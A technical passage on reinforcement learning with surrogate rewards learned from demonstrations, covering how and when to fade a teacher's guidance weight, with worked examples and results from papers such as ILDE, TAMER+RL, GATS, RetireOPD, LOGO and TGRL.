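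Another remedy is to keep updating the predictor on the states the agent actually reaches, as GAIL does, and to push the agent to visit more of them. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine the two in a method called ILDE. It needs the recordings but no further help from the teacher. The agent's reward is the sum of three parts:

- A discriminator reward like GAIL's.
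- A curiosity reward. A model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong.
- A spread bonus, which is larger when a state lies far from the other states the agent has recently visited.

The curiosity reward encourages the agent to go where the demonstrations are a poor guide, the opposite of Random Expert Distillation's reward for familiarity.

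Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games. The teacher was a trained agent, and each demonstration covered only the first 10% of its play up to losing a life. The table shows the true game score for each combination of rewards over ten runs.

| Reward | Average score relative to the teacher | Games in which it beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 0.37 | 1 |
| Discriminator and spread | 0.64 | 2 |
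| Discriminator and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 |
| Curiosity and spread | 4.71 | 5 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 |

The discriminator alone failed with so little data, even though it kept training on the agent's own states. So retraining the predictor isn't enough when there are few demonstrations. Almost all the improvement came from curiosity. Adding the discriminator to curiosity lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50, while adding it to curiosity and spread raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33. Scores also varied widely between runs, with ILDE averaging 70,566 in *Q\*bert* with a standard deviation of 75,310.

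These results are better evidence about Atari games than about how to repair a surrogate. A player who keeps reaching new screens usually scores points, so curiosity is a good stand-in for the task reward. Zhao and colleagues state that their method assumes the task rewards novelty. On four simulated robots, the method had only a small advantage over curiosity alone, and on Walker2D the scores were nearly the same, at 998 compared with 997. Rewarding a robot that works near people for reaching unfamiliar states could be dangerous. It is safer to use exploration to collect data for checking or retraining the predictor than to make it a lasting part of the reward.

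### A test procedure

An engineer can check a surrogate reward in three steps before trusting it without a teacher.

1. **Hold back whole demonstrations.** Train the predictor without them, then compare its confidence on them with its confidence on the training demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues did this with 25 extra recordings. The plain discriminator gave the training recordings scores near 1 and classed the new ones as the agent's, with scores below 0.5, while TRAIL scored both sets alike. Single steps are not enough, because neighbouring steps in a recording are almost identical. Some of the held-back recordings should have different lighting or rearranged objects, to expose accidental patterns that the training recordings share. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-back data stand up equally well to optimisation, so this check has some predictive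 value, but it can't cover states that no teacher visited.

2. **Freeze the predictor and train new agents from scratch.** Some should learn from the surrogate alone, which tests the reward, and others from the task reward plus the surrogate at its intended weight, which tests the actual plan. Training several predictors, with several agents on each, helps to separate a bad predictor from an unlucky agent. At least one group should use a different algorithm or discount. Another group should receive a constant reward, because any score that it reaches requires no knowledge of the teacher.

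3. **Plot the surrogate reward against the task reward throughout training.** At regular intervals, run the agent without further learning and record its average surrogate reward per step, its success at the task and its KL divergence from the clone. The per-step average prevents longer episodes from looking like better imitation. If the surrogate reward rises while success falls, go back to the checkpoint where success was highest. Where nothing measures success automatically, a person can rate a sample of attempts, which takes far less time than supervising the training. The chosen checkpoint then needs a fresh test from new starting positions, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The DDQN result that Booth and colleagues singled out for its large gap lost 40% of its score when they repeated it.

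## Reducing the weight on a timetable or by experience

A surrogate reward helps most before the agent's first success. Once the agent earns the task reward regularly, the surrogate helps less and can keep the agent on a worse route. Engineers therefore often lower the surrogate weight $\lambda$ during training. The simplest methods lower $\lambda$ as episodes pass, or as the agent repeats an action in a state, without measuring how well the agent performs.

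### Timetables

A timetable fixes $\lambda$ for every episode before training starts. The table shows four timetables, each starting at $\lambda = 2$, where $k$ is the number of episodes completed.

| Timetable | Weight | After 50 episodes | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear | $2(1 - k/200)$, then 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | $2 \times 0.99^k$ | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
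| Hard stop | 2 for 100 episodes, then 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long run, the three declining timetables apply about the same total weight, 200, but spread it differently. The exponential timetable lowers the weight quickly at first and then keeps it small for a long time. It never reaches withdrawal, a weight of exactly zero, unless the engineer adds a cut-off.

*Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) reports that an exponential decline did worse than a linear one for agents that imitated an oracle instead of a person. The exponential decline multiplied the weight by 0.95 every 1,000 steps, which removed too much guidance early and too little later. A fixed weight limited the agents' exploration late in training. A slower exponential decline might have done better.

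A hard stop removes the bonus from one episode to the next, but the agent's value estimates still include it. At $\lambda = 2$, the delivery robot from the two-route example values the teacher's route at 14.8. After a hard stop the route is worth 4, so the estimate has to fall by 10.8. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which studies robots whose reward changes partway through training, suggests that such jumps can destabilise the policy and that a very long transition wastes computation.

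### The delivery robot on an exponential timetable

In the two-route example, circling forever pays while $\lambda$ is above 1.11, and the teacher's longer route beats the shortcut while $\lambda$ is above 0.59. If $\lambda$ starts at 2 and shrinks by 1% per episode, it crosses those thresholds when

$$k > \frac{\ln(1.111/2)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 58.5, \qquad k > \frac{\ln(0.588/2)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 121.8 .$$

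The incentive to loop therefore ends after 59 episodes, and the preference for the teacher's longer route ends after 122. In between, that route is the best policy, so the robot has a reason to practise reaching the goal. The linear timetable in the table crosses the same thresholds after 89 and 142 episodes. Under the hard stop, looping is the best policy for all 100 episodes with a bonus and the shortcut is best immediately afterwards, so the teacher's route is never the best policy.

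These figures say which policy earns the most at each point, and the robot may take much longer to find it. Suppose it treats each route as a single choice, with an initial estimate of zero for the shortcut. It tries the shortcut once every 50 episodes, and each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. Ignoring the small bonus, the estimate after $n$ tries is

$$7\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

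which first exceeds 4, the value of the teacher's route, on the ninth try. That comes at around episode 450, more than 300 episodes after the incentive disappeared. If the robot has stopped exploring by then, it may never switch.

The estimate for the teacher's route also still reflects old bonuses. With the same learning rate and one trip per episode, it lags about ten episodes behind the timetable, which matters little here. The lag can be far longer for an algorithm that trains on stored experience. If the engineer stores each step's total reward, the agent keeps learning from bonuses at their old weights. If the engineer stores the task reward and the confidence separately, the program can recompute the total with the current $\lambda$ and avoid this problem.

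### Eight ways to use a frozen model

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested how an agent should use a frozen model of a human trainer after the trainer has left. The model came from TAMER, so it predicted the trainer's approval, not the trainer's actions. They call the combination with reinforcement learning TAMER+RL.

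The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. Each step costs 1. From the models that 19 people had trained, Knox and Stone chose one of middling quality and the best one. They then ran each of eight methods at least 30 times for 500 episodes. The table compares the reward over all 500 episodes with that of the same learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), without a model. (The λ in its name is a setting of that algorithm and has nothing to do with the surrogate weight.)

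| Use of the predicted approval | How the influence fades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add it to the reward | Weight × 0.98 per episode | Better |
| 2. Give it to the agent as an extra input | No schedule | Worse |
| 3. Use it as the starting values of $Q$ | Learning overwrites it | No consistent gain |
| 4. Add it to $Q$ wherever the agent uses $Q$ | No schedule | Better |
| 5. Offer the most approved action as an extra choice | No schedule | Better with the best model, much worse with the middling one |
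| 6. Add it to $Q$ only when choosing an action | Weight × 0.98 per episode | Best |
| 7. Take the most approved action with probability $p$ | $p$ starts at 1, × 0.98 per episode | Better |
| 8. Turn it into a potential over states | No schedule | Little effect |

Methods 1, 4, 6 and 7, the four that did better over the whole run, also finished with better policies. At a factor of 0.98 per episode, the influence halves in about 34 episodes. During the last 100 episodes, when Knox and Stone measured final performance, it was below a thousandth of its starting value. The agents using methods 1, 6 and 7 were then acting almost entirely on their own, so their advantage came from what they had learned. SARSA(λ) didn't catch up with most of the successful methods even when it had 1,000 episodes.

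Knox and Stone conclude that gentle guidance, removed slowly and smoothly, is associated with good results. Their comparison can't show that the fading caused those results, because they didn't test any method both with and without it. Method 4 worked even though its weight stayed constant.

The agents' initial estimates also mattered, as in Müller and Kudenko's tests. When the estimates started too high, guidance towards a good action made that action look worse than the untried ones at first. Most methods worked better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the return expected from a good policy.

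The results apply only partly to a surrogate reward learned from demonstrations. A TAMER trainer reacts to the agent's mistakes, so the model learns from bad behaviour that demonstrations rarely contain. A predictor trained on demonstrations may therefore be less reliable during the early episodes, when a timetable gives it the most weight.

### Adding to the reward or biasing the choice

Methods 1 and 6 use the same prediction with the same fading weight, but only method 1 includes it in the agent's estimates of future reward. In method 6, the prediction affects only the current choice, much as predicted takeovers do in WHIRL.

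If the bonus only biases action selection, the delivery robot at the junction compares $4 + 0.9\lambda$ for the teacher's route with $7 + 0.1\lambda$ for the shortcut. With accurate estimates, it would prefer the teacher's route only if $\lambda$ were above 3.75, compared with 0.59 when the bonus is part of the reward. A starting weight of 2 would still steer an untrained robot, whose estimates are all about the same, but couldn't override what the robot later learned.

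A follow-up experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) supports this distinction. Two of the paper's authors trained agents for ten episodes, starting after the agents had learned alone for 0, 20 or 60 episodes. The weight depended on experience instead of a timetable. It rose in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback and fell as more steps passed without feedback.

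Biasing the choice of action beat SARSA(λ) alone at every starting time. Adding the predicted approval to the reward did worse than SARSA(λ) alone, though not always significantly. Agents trained this way improved during training, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer's departure and took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to how SARSA(λ) works. It bases each estimate on later ones, so the predicted approval spreads through the values of whole sequences of actions.

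Lingering estimates may not be the whole explanation. The weight took about 100 episodes to fall to a tenth of its starting value, so roughly a third would have remained after 50. The same method had also worked in 2010, when the model was complete before the agent started learning from it. A more cautious conclusion is that a bonus inside the reward is harder to remove cleanly than a bias on the choice of action.

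### Fading with each visit

A timetable lowers the weight everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. A visit-count rule lowers it separately for each pair of state and action. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, developed such a rule for an algorithm called UCBVI-Shaped. An engineer supplies $\tilde V(s)$, a rough guess of the best return obtainable from each state. The agent then receives a bonus of roughly

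$$\frac{\tilde V}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde V$ is the guess for the states that the action leads to. The bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first.

The same rule would quickly correct the delivery robot's incentives if it were applied to a confidence bonus. Suppose the bonus for each step is twice the confidence divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of visits. A looping step at confidence 0.9 then gives a reward of $1.8/\sqrt n - 1$, which is negative from the fourth visit. The teacher's route is worth $4 + 10.8/\sqrt n$, and an untried shortcut is worth 7.6. The two are equal on the ninth trip, and the shortcut is better from the tenth.

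Gupta and colleagues tested whether fading the bonus protects an agent from a misleading guess. An agent that received $\tilde V$ as a plain addition to its reward got stuck in a poor part of a small maze. With the bonus divided by the square root of the visit count, the agent reached the goal. The bonus still encourages the misleading action early on, but it shrinks with each repetition while the task reward stays the same.

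UCBVI-Shaped also uses the guess to cap the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$, where $\beta \ge 1$, and this cap never fades. It lets the agent ignore regions that can't contain the best route, which can save a lot of exploration. The proof that the agent's average loss shrinks over time assumes that the true best value never exceeds the cap. If the guess is too low by more than a factor of $\beta$ along the best route, the agent may rule that route out, however much the bonus has faded.

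The evidence comes from mazes of at most 10 by 20 squares, with three random seeds per experiment. In most tests, the researchers made $\tilde V$ by distorting the true best values, so the guess was better than many engineers could provide. Counting is also difficult for robots, which almost never see exactly the same camera image twice. Gupta and colleagues tried replacing the counts with the prediction error of a neural network, the idea behind Random Expert Distillation. Learning became considerably slower, probably because the estimated counts were noisy.

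A visit count also rises with each attempt, even if the agent learned nothing from it. Every episode visits the starting state, so after 100 failures the bonus for a frequently repeated first action has fallen to a tenth of its original value. If the agent still hasn't reached the goal, the guidance has faded in a state where the agent needs it on every new attempt.

### Robot hands

Recent work on robot hands includes larger tests with human recordings. *EaDex* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recorded a person's hands with one depth camera and adapted the movements to three kinds of simulated robot hand. Pairs of each kind then learned to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer, for nine tasks in total. The agent earned rewards for moving the object and making contact with it, and separate rewards for matching the recorded hand positions and the recorded commands. The two matching rewards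 compare the agent directly with a recording and need no trained predictor.

EaDex combines a timetable with a check on contact. After a waiting period, it multiplies the weights of the two matching rewards by a factor below 1 whenever recent contact rewards are high enough and episodes last long enough. An agent that never learns to make stable contact therefore keeps both rewards at full weight. EaDex also waits a minimum interval between cuts and never lowers the weights below a floor above zero.

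Fading the weights instead of keeping them fixed raised the average success rate over the nine tasks from 23.5% to 36.5%. Zhao and colleagues explain that fixed weights make the agent copy noise in the camera's estimates of the hands. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the result is good evidence against keeping the initial weights throughout, but it doesn't show that fading beats a lower constant weight.

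They also added fading to an existing system, DexMachina, on three tasks with more accurate recordings. The score rose from 9.0% to 57.9% for a ketchup bottle, from 9.1% to 23.0% for a waffle iron and from 28.1% to 35.1% for a mixer. The ketchup result varied by about 28 points either way. The scores without fading come from DexMachina's original paper, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gains.

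Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UniBYD*, divide training into three phases:

1. **Imitation.** The agent earns rewards for matching the person's movements. The simulator executes a mixture of the agent's action and the recorded one, and the recorded share falls linearly from 100% to zero over 150 epochs (rounds of training).
2. **Transition.** The imitation weight falls and the weight on completing the task rises. This phase starts when success passes 80% after epoch 100, or after epoch 150 at the latest.
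3. **Independent practice.** The imitation weight is at its minimum, and the reward for completing the task dominates.

During the transition, the imitation weight is its maximum times $1 - f$, where $f = 2(\text{success rate} - 0.2)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. At 20% success the agent keeps the full weight, at 45% half of it, and at 70% the minimum. An agent that learns fast enough to enter the transition early, by passing 80%, therefore drops from the full weight to the minimum in one step instead of smoothly.

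When Tian and colleagues removed the fading, success on one representative task fell from 93.0% to 75.4%. Their mug example shows what an agent can gain by departing from the demonstration. The person held the mug with three fingers through the handle, but the robot's fingers were too wide to do the same. ManipTrans, a system that kept imitating the person, dropped the mug, while UniBYD put two fingers through the handle and used the little finger as a brace.

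### A comparison in network defence

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) tested gradual fading and hard stops with several kinds of guidance. Their agents defended a simulated computer network. The teacher was another agent, trained for 100 episodes, so it was competent early on but easy to surpass. Each result is the average of ten runs of 500 episodes.

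In the surrogate-like version, the agent earned a bonus of 2.5 for the action the teacher recommended and 1.0 for another action on the same computer. The researchers either stopped the bonus at episode 40 or cut it by 10% every eight episodes. Neither schedule noticeably improved on learning without a teacher, and all three agents ended at a score of about 60.

Two other kinds of guidance did help early in training. One, action masking, reduced the probability of every action the teacher hadn't recommended. The agents scored high from the start, but their scores dropped clearly when the teacher's influence ended. When that influence faded gradually, the score fell from about 50 to about 40 before recovering. Masking fewer actions gave a lower initial score and a smaller drop. Masking improves the agent's behaviour without teaching it much about the masked actions, so some loss is to be expected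 when the masking ends.

The most effective technique was an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that directly raised the probability of the recommended action. Agents trained with it matched the teacher by about episode 20, compared with episode 110 for unaided agents, whether the guidance faded gradually or stopped abruptly. The unaided agents had caught up by episode 180.

In this experiment, the form of the guidance mattered more than how it ended, probably because the agent learns from a bonus only when it happens to choose the recommended action, while the auxiliary loss identifies that action every time. But Tholl and colleagues report only one pair of bonus sizes, and the ordinary reward was apparently enough for unaided agents to learn quickly. A bonus could still be useful where the task reward is rare.

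### Too early or too late

If the weight fades too early, the agent has to rely on rare rewards before it can earn them. In the earlier task that needs ten correct actions in a row, an agent that gets each action right 60% of the time succeeds about once in 165 attempts, which may be enough for it to keep learning. At 40%, it succeeds about once in 9,500. A modest difference in skill when the weight fades can therefore determine whether the agent improves or forgets what it has learned.

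If the weight fades too late, the agent keeps practising the teacher's habits. The delivery robot loses 3 on every trip by the longer route, but it still reaches the goal and can switch to the shorter route later if it has time left and keeps exploring. When the task reward is rare and the teacher is competent, fading late is usually the safer mistake. Fading late is riskier if the recordings are noisy or the agent's body differs from the teacher's, because the agent may then be unable to succeed by imitation at all, as with the mug.

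Tian and colleagues tested what happens on one task when the reward for completing it begins too early or too late in training. The default starting epoch gave 98.2% success, compared with 81.8% when the reward began 50% earlier and 86.5% when it began 50% later.

The harm from keeping the teacher's influence also depends on how good the teacher is. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems with guidance from a much stronger model. Lowering the weight on this guidance linearly gave an average score of 45.6, compared with 44.1 at a constant weight. The difference may be small because the teacher's habits were mostly better than the student's.

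A timetable still has to suit the speed at which a particular agent learns, and a few trial runs may not show which one does. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), in which a small language model guided a larger one, tested linear timetables of different lengths on three sets of tasks. Average success was 68.3% with a length of 20, 59.6% with 40, 63.3% with 60 and 63.5% with 80. On one set, success fell from 47.1% at 20 to 29.7% at 40, then rose to 45.1% at 60. An engineer who had tried only the first two lengths would probably have concluded that longer guidance was harmful. Repeating each length with several random seeds would help separate the effect of the timetable from chance.

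## Reducing the weight as the agent catches up with its teacher

A training program can also measure the agent's performance and lower the surrogate weight as it improves. Faster learners then lose the guidance sooner, and nobody has to choose the length of a schedule.

In the main 2026 experiments on such rules, the teachers are trained models. A model can attempt the agent's tasks, so researchers can compare the two success rates, and it can give a probability for any action in any situation the agent reaches. A person who has left can do neither, so with human recordings the frozen predictor would have to supply the probabilities. The engineer would also need a success rate for the person or the cloned policy, measured on the agent's tasks with the same starting positions, time limit and definition of success.

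### On-policy distillation

The language-model experiments use on-policy distillation. The student, which is the model in training, writes its own attempt at a task. A frozen teacher model then computes the probability that it would have given to each token of that attempt. The score for token $y_n$ is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's,

$$A_n = \ln \pi_T(y_n|h_n) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_n|h_n),$$

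where $h_n$ is everything that came before the token: the task, the earlier tokens and the environment's responses. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the score is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.91 and training makes it less likely.

This is the KL penalty for language models described earlier, with the teacher as the reference policy, so the teacher's log-probability again acts as a surrogate reward. In these experiments, each token's score changes only that token's probability and doesn't count towards the return of earlier tokens. The scores therefore can't add up to an incentive to loop, and the student has no inflated value estimates to unlearn when the teacher leaves.

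The student learns from the task reward through GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It attempts each task eight times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all eight fail equally, the group provides no signal. Before training, a student with 7 billion parameters (7B) completed only 0.26% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. At that rate, about 98% of groups would contain no success, but distillation still provides a signal for them.

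### GATS

*Guide, Then Let Go* combines the two signals with a rule called gap-adaptive teacher scheduling, or GATS. The weight on distillation is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{M_S}{M_T},\, 0\right),$$

where $M_T$ is the teacher's average success rate over the last five updates of its own training and $M_S$ is the student's average over its five most recent updates. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 3B teacher had an $M_T$ of 0.74. A student that scores 0.37 therefore has a weight of $1 - 0.37/0.74 = 0.5$, and one that scores 0.74 has a weight of zero. The first time the student reaches the teacher's score, the program withdraws the teacher permanently, even if the student's score later drops.

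The rule is based on a small experiment. The researchers saved eight versions of a 3B student at different levels of skill and trained each for 15 more updates, with and without distillation from a 1.5B teacher. When the teacher's success rate was 41.3 points higher than the student's, distillation added 14.1 points. When the teacher led by 9.6 points, it added 2.2. When the student led by 0.8 points, distillation subtracted 3.0, and when the student led by 9.9, it subtracted 20.8. Distillation switched from helping to hurting near parity, but the experiment covered only one teacher and one set of tasks, and the researchers don't claim that parity is always the best time to withdraw the teacher.

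The main comparison used ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, after 150 updates. The preset schedule is an existing method called ATOD.

| Training | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 40.89 | 40.89 | 50.78 |
| Task reward only | 52.97 | 61.93 | 52.97 |
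| Fixed teacher weight | 39.11 | 40.94 | 51.20 |
| Preset schedule | 49.69 | 47.66 | 61.20 |
| GATS | 64.84 | 66.30 | 64.74 |

With a fixed weight, every student finished close to its teacher's score. Students with a 1.5B teacher therefore scored far below what they achieved with no teacher. The preset schedule recovered part of that loss, but only GATS made students score higher with the weak teacher than without one. A better teacher does less harm if its weight stays high for too long. With the stronger 3B teacher, the preset schedule came much closer to GATS overall and beat it on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, 78.65% to 76.56%.

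GATS also outperformed training on the task reward alone when the comparison included the computing time for training and running the 3B teacher. Given the same computing time as 150 updates on the task reward alone, GATS had a success rate 13 to 18 points higher on the training tasks.

These results don't isolate the effect of adapting the weight, because ATOD also changes how much individual turns count. The linear timetables described earlier are a cleaner comparison. GATS averaged 69.7% on the same three sets of tasks, only 1.4 points more than the best linear timetable. A linear timetable that ended at the same updates as GATS's withdrawals reached only 63.9%, which suggests that how the weight changes along the way matters, as well as when it ends. But the repeated evaluations all used the same trained student, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.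 The clearest advantage of GATS is that the engineer doesn't have to search for the right timetable length.

### RetireOPD

*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weight constant at 0.01 and then sets it to zero at a point determined by the program, rather than lowering it gradually. The teacher is the same size as the student but receives written tips, such as to clean an object before putting it away. It is first trained on the task reward to use these tips. The student never sees them and must learn the behaviour through distillation.

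The program checks two conditions every five updates:

- **The gap has stopped shrinking.** If $\bar K_m$ is the average token score in the latest five updates and $\bar K_{m-1}$ the average in the five before, then $(\bar K_m - \bar K_{m-1})/\bar K_m$ must be at least 0.
- **The student is competent.** Its success rate, averaged over the last two checks, must be at least 90% of the teacher's.

The average token score is negative while the two models differ. If it rises from −0.20 to −0.15, the ratio is −0.33, so the student is still approaching the teacher. If it then falls to −0.16, the ratio is 0.06, which meets the condition. The 3B teacher succeeded on 79.7% of ALFWorld tasks, so its student needed an average success rate of about 72%.

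Yu and colleagues derive the gap condition from the directions in which the two signals push the student. Let $g$ be the direction in which the task reward rises fastest, and $h$ the direction in which the discrepancy between student and teacher rises fastest. Training moves the student along $g - \lambda h$, so for small steps the discrepancy changes at the rate

$$g \cdot h - \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

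If this isn't negative, $g \cdot h$ must be positive (unless $h$ is zero, in which case the teacher adds nothing). Improving at the task then moves the student away from the teacher, and removing the teacher speeds up the gain in reward by $\lambda\, g \cdot h$. In one successful ALFWorld episode, for example, the student correctly took a cooled tomato to the microwave, but the teacher gave that move a very low score.

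The reverse doesn't hold, because when $g \cdot h$ is positive but smaller than $\lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$, the discrepancy keeps falling even though the teacher is already slowing the student down. Apart from noise, the gap condition therefore tends to withdraw the teacher too late.

The competence condition is needed because, early in training, the gap may stop shrinking for a few updates by chance while the student still fails most tasks. Competence alone isn't enough, because a student that has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate may still be learning from the teacher.

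The experiments support using both conditions less strongly than the argument does. With both, the 3B student lost its teacher at step 60 and reached 93.8% on ALFWorld. With only the competence condition, it lost its teacher at step 50, and with only the gap condition, at step 100. It reached 89.0% in both cases. The validation set has 128 tasks, so the difference is about six tasks, which could be chance. The runs must also have differed in some other way, because dropping the competence condition delayed withdrawal, and removing a requirement cannot delay it within the same run. The evidence for withdrawing the teacher at all is stronger, because the student that kept its teacher reached only 82.8%.

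The table shows success rates in percent for all the models. Teacher and student have the same size in each row.

| Task and size | Task reward only | Constant weight | RetireOPD | Teacher, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 81.2 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 75.0 | 82.8 | 93.8 | 79.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 81.2 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 90.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
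| WebShop, 3B | 63.3 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 64.8 |
| WebShop, 7B | 72.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 78.9 |

Here a constant weight beat the task reward alone in every row, whereas in the GATS experiments a constant weight always did worse. A likely reason is that the GATS comparison used a constant weight of 1, which is a hundred times larger. Another possible reason is that the teachers in RetireOPD were better than students trained on the task reward alone. When Yu and colleagues raised their weight to 0.1, the student learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. An engineer who can't tell when to withdraw the guidance may therefore lose less performance by keeping its weight small.

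A better learning algorithm can provide some of the same benefit. GiGPO, which learns from the task reward alone, brought the 3B model to 92.2% on ALFWorld, almost as high as RetireOPD, but to only 69.5% on WebShop.

The gap stopped shrinking between step 50 and step 90, depending on the model and the task, so no single stopping step would have suited all of them. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher becomes useful again later by removing it at step 60 and bringing it back at step 90. That student did worse than one that continued alone.

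### Limiting how far guidance can move the agent

Some older methods get by without a teacher score. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, start from recorded demonstrations, as an engineer with a human teacher would, though their recordings came from imperfect control policies. Their algorithm, LOGO, replaces the surrogate weight with a limit on distance. Each round has two steps:

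1. The agent improves its policy on the task reward alone, which gives an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$.
2. The agent moves as close as it can to the teacher's policy $\pi_b$ without going too far from the intermediate one:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_{k+1/2}) \le \delta_k \text{ in every state.}$$

Suppose the task step leaves the agent with a 50% chance of taking the teacher's action in some state. With a limit $\delta_k$ of 0.37, the guidance step can raise this chance to 90%, but with a limit of 0.02 it can raise it only to about 60%. LOGO starts with a large limit and shrinks it adaptively during training. The task reward always has its full effect before the guidance step, which can make only small corrections late in training.

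Rengarajan and colleagues prove that guidance helps early on if, in every state, the teacher's action is better on average than the agent's by some fixed margin. A person who has never been in a state may well not meet this condition there. Once the condition fails, the guidance step can lower the return by at most

$$\frac{3 R_{\max}\,\delta_k}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.01 allows a loss of 300, although the highest possible return is only 100. To guarantee a loss below 1, the limit has to be under about 0.00003. The proof therefore supports shrinking the limit towards zero but gives little protection before then. In practice the method did well. On simulated robots with rare rewards, LOGO came close to an agent trained with a detailed reward, and it also worked on a small wheeled robot.

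### Comparing two learners

Another approach is to train a second agent without the teacher and check which one does better. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, train a main agent on the task reward plus the teacher's guidance, and an auxiliary agent on the task reward alone. They require the main agent to do at least as well at the task as the auxiliary one. A number $m$, which is never negative, enforces this requirement and sets the weight:

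$$m \leftarrow m - \mu\,(J_{\text{main}} - J_{\text{aux}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1 + m},$$

where $J$ is an agent's return from the task, $\mu$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is the largest allowed weight. When the auxiliary agent is ahead, $m$ grows and the teacher's weight falls. When the main agent is ahead, the weight rises again. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in the update, which would do the opposite.)

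The rule could be applied to the delivery robot's confidence bonus. The main robot takes the teacher's route, worth 4, and the auxiliary robot has found the shortcut, worth 7. With $\alpha = 2$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $m$ starting at zero, each comparison adds 0.3 to $m$. After the ninth comparison, $\lambda$ is 0.54, which is below the 0.59 at which the shortcut becomes the better route for the main robot too.

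This only works if the auxiliary robot finds the shortcut. If it never reaches the goal, the main robot stays ahead and the teacher keeps its full weight, even if a smaller weight would be better. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by letting both agents learn from a shared store of experience, half of it collected by each. The auxiliary agent can then learn from successes that the teacher's guidance produced, even if it would never have succeeded alone. They also train separate value estimates for the task reward and the guidance, so a change in $\lambda$ takes effect at once, without bonuses from the old weight remaining in the estimates.

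The Tiger Door maze from the TGRL paper shows why a teacher's success rate can be a poor target. The teacher sees which of two cells holds the goal and which holds a trap, so it walks straight to the goal. The agent can't tell which is which until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. An agent that only imitates the teacher never learns to touch the button, so it guesses and succeeds half the time. GATS would keep some weight on the teacher as long as the agent fell short of the teacher's score, even though imitating the teacher is holding the agent back. TGRL can lower the weight as soon as the auxiliary agent learns to use the button.

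*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) applies a similar constraint to a bonus for exploration. Its algorithm, EIPO, alternates between a policy that maximises the task reward and one that also receives the bonus, and it adjusts the relative weight of the task reward by comparing the two policies. The comparison doesn't depend on where the bonus comes from, so it should also work for a surrogate reward learned from a person. However, the method requires training a second policy, which also takes up practice time on a real robot.

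### Reward trends and interventions

Two robotics methods from 2026 reduce the teacher's role by tracking the agent alone. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting*, the teacher is OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The version used in the main tests succeeded at only 40% of attempts. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, use it to suggest the direction of a movement but leave its size to the agent. The number of suggestions per round of practice is

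$$N = \max\!\big(N_{\min},\, \lfloor N_{\max}\, e^{-\kappa\,\Delta \bar r} \rfloor\big),$$

where $\Delta \bar r$ is the recent gain in average reward and $\kappa$ sets how fast the number falls. The weight on the suggestions follows the same trend. A gain in reward falls back to zero when learning levels off, whether the agent is stuck or has mastered the task, so this formula alone would bring the teacher back at the end. Moroncelli and colleagues therefore shut the teacher off permanently once rewards have risen steadily and the gain exceeds 3.

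Moroncelli and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because the measure hovered around 2 in runs that were still stuck. The threshold is in units of reward, so an engineer who multiplied all the rewards by ten would have to choose it again. They also warn that the rule may be brittle where outcomes are very random.

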